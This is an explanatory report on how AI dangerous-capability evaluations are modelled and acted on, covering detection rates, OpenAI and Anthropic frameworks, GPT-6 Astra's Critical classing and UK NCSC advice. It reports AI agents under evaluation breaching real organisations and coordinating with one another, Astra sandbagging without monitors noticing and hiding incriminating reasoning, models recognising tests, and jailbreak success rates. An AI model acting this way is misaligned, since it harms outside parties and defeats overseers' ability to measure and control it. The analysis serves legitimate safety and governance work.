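SaferAI's estimates depend on the hardest task a model is known to solve, so they will be too low if evaluators have missed a more dangerous ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how this error could change as AI models improve.

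They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. Let *y* be the AI model's true level and *r* the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If *r* is the same at every level, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level *x* is

P(estimate ≤ *x*) = e^(−*r*(*y* − *x*))

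If *r* varies, the area under the sensitivity curve between *x* and *y* replaces *r*(*y* − *x*).

Suppose a model's true level is 7. With a sensitivity (*r*) of 2, the chance that the tests find nothing above level 5 is e^−4, or 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is e^−1, or 37%. On average, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/*r*, which is half a level at a sensitivity of 2 and two levels at a sensitivity of 0.5.

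Bova and colleagues then set a danger threshold at level 5 and let AI models gain one level per period until they reached level 10.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Below 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 periods |

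The tests in the last row are worse than those in the second, yet the average delay is shorter. The average leaves out crossings that evaluators never detect, and the last row has far more of those. A developer that reports how quickly it noticed past dangers could likewise look better because it missed more of them.

Sensitivity might fall in this way if developers built good tests for today's models and ran out of time or money to build harder ones. But if evaluators tested only for the most severe dangers, they would hardly notice the danger growing until it was well past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests close to the current level and harder ones.

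The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *r* for a real set of tests. The model also assumes there are no false positives and measures danger by capability, so indolent findings count as dangerous too. More sensitive tests would miss fewer capabilities but would not show which capabilities would lead to harm.

### What could replace missing outcomes

There are almost no cases of catastrophic AI misuse to check a prediction against, and waiting would not help much. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the true risk were 1% a year and 60% if it were 5% a year, so ten such years would be only 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk.

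Smaller, more frequent harms offer more data. Researchers could predict next year's ransomware losses with and without better AI models, then see which prediction was closer. But losses change a lot for other reasons. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, so a 20% rise due to AI would be hard to detect. Victims also don't report every attack, and hardly anyone records failed attempts.

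For everyday misuse, researchers can at least estimate how often people attempt it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines a model's refusal rate with how common each type of request is, which gives an estimate of how often the model answers unsafely, though not of how often someone is injured as a result. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests in a test. If 5 in every 10,000 real requests are self-harm requests, about 1 in 100,000 of all requests would be a self-harm request that the model doesn't refuse. Two types of request with similar refusal rates can differ more than tenfold on this measure.

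Near misses can show how often attackers pass the early steps. Suppose investigators examine 100 break-ins at hospitals and find that 20 attackers reached the patient records but none locked the backups. That gives a fair estimate of how often attackers reach the records, but the true success rate for locking the backups could still be as high as 14%. The estimate for locking the backups would also be biased if hospitals reported only the attacks they had stopped.

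Forecasts are useful if someone scores them later. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so a 90% forecast of something that did not happen scores 0.81, and a 60% forecast scores 0.36 (lower is better). So far, forecasters have overestimated how many novices would finish the laboratory trial, and a model solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI expected, so researchers cannot correct these errors by shifting every forecast in the same direction.

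**Harder tests** are probably the most practical substitute for data on actual harm. Researchers could use an AI model's results on single challenges to predict how often it will complete a cyber range, and record the prediction before running the test. They could then predict its results on a range with human defenders. If a risk model can't predict results on these harder tests, there is little reason to trust its predictions about real attacks. Even if it can, the step from the most realistic test to actual harm remains unchecked.

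### Two sets of real breaches

In 2026, AI models under test broke into real organisations on at least two occasions. These incidents are closer to outcome data than any simulation. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

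These cases show that a capability test can lead to a real breach with no criminal involved. The breaches required both skill and a failure of the barriers around the test, and a capability score measures only the skill. SaferAI's nine scenarios do not cover such an event, because the attacker in each is a person or group using AI. A breach is also much less severe than a catastrophe, so even these cases are surrogate endpoints.

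They also show how easily outcome data can go missing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Without that discovery, the attack might have been recorded as an ordinary one.

A handful of breaches is not enough to calibrate a risk model, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar evaluations ended without one. Four breaches in 400 evaluations would be a rate of 1%, but four in 40,000 would be 0.01%. Using only the known breaches would be like estimating the death rate for Grade Group 1 prostate cancer from a list of the men who died.

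The attack by 700 agents is closer to a single event than to 700 separate cases, because METR found that the agents had exchanged messages and files and so could influence one another's actions. The models were also doing hacking exercises at the time, so their rate of attack would not apply to ordinary use, just as a cancer rate from a hospital clinic does not apply to a screening programme.

To calculate a rate, researchers would need a cohort of all evaluations in which a model could have reached an outside system, including those where nothing happened. Developers could compile one from their own logs. This rate would give the probability that a test leads to a breach, but not the probability that a criminal with the same model would cause a disaster.

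## How do developers and governments act on graded findings?

Without a reliable probability of harm, developers sort models into risk classes and attach safeguards to each class.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

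- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** A plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

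The five criteria require a pathway to exist, but they don't require anyone to be likely to complete it, so a capability could meet all five and still be indolent. OpenAI does consider later steps in some cases. In 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, noting that a weapon-maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

The three areas it tracks each have two thresholds.

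| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
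| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified those development safeguards when it wrote the 2025 version of its framework, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

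Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, small improvements add up rather than each being judged harmless on its own. It also means a model can be rated High even if last year's models already offered the same help.

To classify a model, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it describes as proxies for the thresholds. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. If a model crosses a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm in the planned release, match each with safeguards and assess the remaining risk.

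### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy since September 2023, most recently version 3.3 of 26 May 2026. Since a complete rewrite in February, the policy has included Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models.

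Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Like OpenAI's High level, CB-1 covers known weapons, but it includes deploying them as well as making them.

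Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. Saving experts time does not show that the model could enable a novice to complete the pathway. The largest laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, so it could not settle whether Mythos Preview could do so.

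Version 3.3 of the policy changed the definition of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier definition covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new definition, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

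Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing a top specialist might meet the old definition and not the new one. "Below CB-2" may therefore mean something different before and after May 2026, much as the meaning of a Gleason score of 6 changed when pathologists revised the grading rules.

### How OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical

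On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its evidence ranged from single skills to short chains of steps.

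| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 100%, though Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training |
| Attacking 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code | Far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol; Astra also found and used two unknown flaws |
| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | Opening a file in the browser let Astra run commands on the computer |
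| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control |

The browser attack combined several steps and got past the sandbox, so it was much closer to real harm than a benchmark score. But a criminal would still have to get a victim to open the file, then keep access to the computer, avoid detection and do serious damage. OpenAI's announcement cited no attack on a whole network.

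The evidence mainly supports the first half of the Critical definition, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems. The second half requires a model to carry out a whole attack when given a high-level goal. UK AISI's Zero Energy results came closer to testing that, but AISI published them three months after OpenAI released Astra.

The classification also depends on what "hardened" means. OpenAI's threshold gives no number for "many" systems and no standard for "hardened" ones, so classifying Astra as Critical does not necessarily contradict Irregular's view that fully hardened targets were beyond Astra's abilities.

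OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restricted functions. The public version can review code for security problems but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate an attack), according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with an 8.5% chance per try would still have a 59% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once in ten tries. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

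### Companies that approve their own threat models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can ask outsiders for tests and opinions, but it makes the final decision. If its threat model omits a pathway to harm, its tests may never examine it.

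The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity, and noted that the response to Critical capabilities was still undecided. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. During that time, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

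Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Phrases such as "may consider" also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment to pause development. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

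The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers worked for SaferAI, which has its own views on how companies should manage risk. They scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in 2026. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers, which addresses part of the researchers' criticism.

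Some governments have given these company policies legal force. Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to regulators. California requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague commitment is also harder to break, so a law that enforces a company's own wording could discourage the company from being specific.

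### When a low probability justifies action

A risk class does not give a probability, but a simple rule shows how high the probability would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that a model leads to a particular harm in a year, *A* the loss that a safeguard would avert if the harm were otherwise going to happen, and *C* the yearly cost of the safeguard. On average, the safeguard averts a loss of *pA*, so a developer should use it when

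*pA* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*A*

This is the threshold probability from decision curve analysis, expressed in money. The table uses invented numbers for a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the probability of each harm, which also halves the expected loss.

| Harm | Loss if it happens | Loss averted (*A*) | Act if the yearly probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a group of hospitals | $400 million | $200 million | 50% |
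| National power failure | $20 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Severe harm on OpenAI's scale | $400 billion | $200 billion | 0.05% |

For the largest harm, a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance is enough to justify the safeguard. A developer that could only estimate the probability as between 0.1% and 5% should therefore still use it, even though the capability would probably do no severe harm that year.

Developers can also use the rule to estimate what a better test is worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a capability is indolent and a 20% chance that it carries a 1% yearly risk of the $400 billion harm. The average yearly risk is 0.2%, so the developer should act. A perfect pathway test would save the $100 million cost of the safeguard in the 80% of cases where it was unnecessary, so the test would be worth up to $80 million. If testing delayed the safeguard by a year, the expected loss would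 be $400 million, far more than the test could save.

With large enough losses, however, the rule can justify almost any restriction. If the loss were $400 trillion, the threshold would fall to one in two million, a probability that no evaluation can distinguish from zero. Developers would then have to restrict every model, and grading the findings would no longer help them decide.

### The costs of acting early

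Precautionary classing means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold when evaluators cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, as it had for biology in 2025. Anthropic has done something similar without changing a model's class. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk and committed to doing the same for later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

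The case for acting early is strong when safeguards take months to build and testers may have missed an ability. Waiting for Zero Energy would have meant either releasing Astra without the extra protection or delaying it for three months.

But the limits can considerably hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned false alarms could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical too, and tightened the limits further. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, and that OpenAI acknowledges the limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws.

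Restrictions on security researchers can also increase the risk. In another invented example, suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a $400 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%, but its restrictions slow defenders' repairs, which adds back 0.04 percentage points. The expected yearly saving falls from $400 million to $240 million. That would still justify spending $100 million a year on the safeguard, but if slower repairs added back 0.08 points, the saving would be only $80 million and would not justify the expense.

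The benefit may not last long either. AISI's reporting suggests that models with public weights trail the leading ones by four to six months. If attackers could switch to an unrestricted model after five months, the safeguard in the table would avert only about five-twelfths as much loss in its first year, so the threshold for the severe harm would rise from 0.05% to 0.12%. Restricting the leading model still delays attackers, which is especially useful if defenders use those months to repair their systems.

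### Staged access, monitoring and retesting

The AI equivalent of active surveillance is to release a model gradually, watch how people use it and keep testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying users and outside developers. A small group of testers received the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

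A few days' delay before general release leaves little time to notice misuse. The separate access for security work is probably the more important restriction, because it stays in place after the release.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), automated monitors cover all external use in which Astra operates tools. They check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed a system for its internal work to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

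Monitoring works only if the danger leaves visible signs. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. These tests show what Astra can do under instruction. In other tests, OpenAI found that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

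OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if a change in how people can use a model makes the earlier assessment unreliable, for example if OpenAI publishes the weights or lets users train the model further. The company also reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that the jailbreaks still fail.

Retesting matters because safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. Early versions of the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models are Critical in biology but is not confident, partly because they may have deliberately underperformed.

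### The British response to Zero Energy

Governments can also reduce the risk by strengthening defences, however a developer classifies its model. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the UK's NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reports that he expects models with public weights to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

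The NCSC's advice covers several steps of an attack like the one on the hospital.

| Attacker's step | NCSC advice |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Remove unnecessary internet connections, repair flaws within hours and take systems offline if nobody can maintain them |
| Taking over an administrator's account | Protect those accounts and use passkeys, which replace passwords |
| Escaping notice | Monitor continuously for signs of a break-in |
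| Locking files and backups | Keep tested backups and practise isolating and restoring systems |

Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The measures are useful even if the capability turns out to be indolent, because they also protect against human attackers. If they halved an attacker's chance of success at each of the four steps, the chance of completing the attack would fall by a factor of 16, whichever AI model the attacker used.
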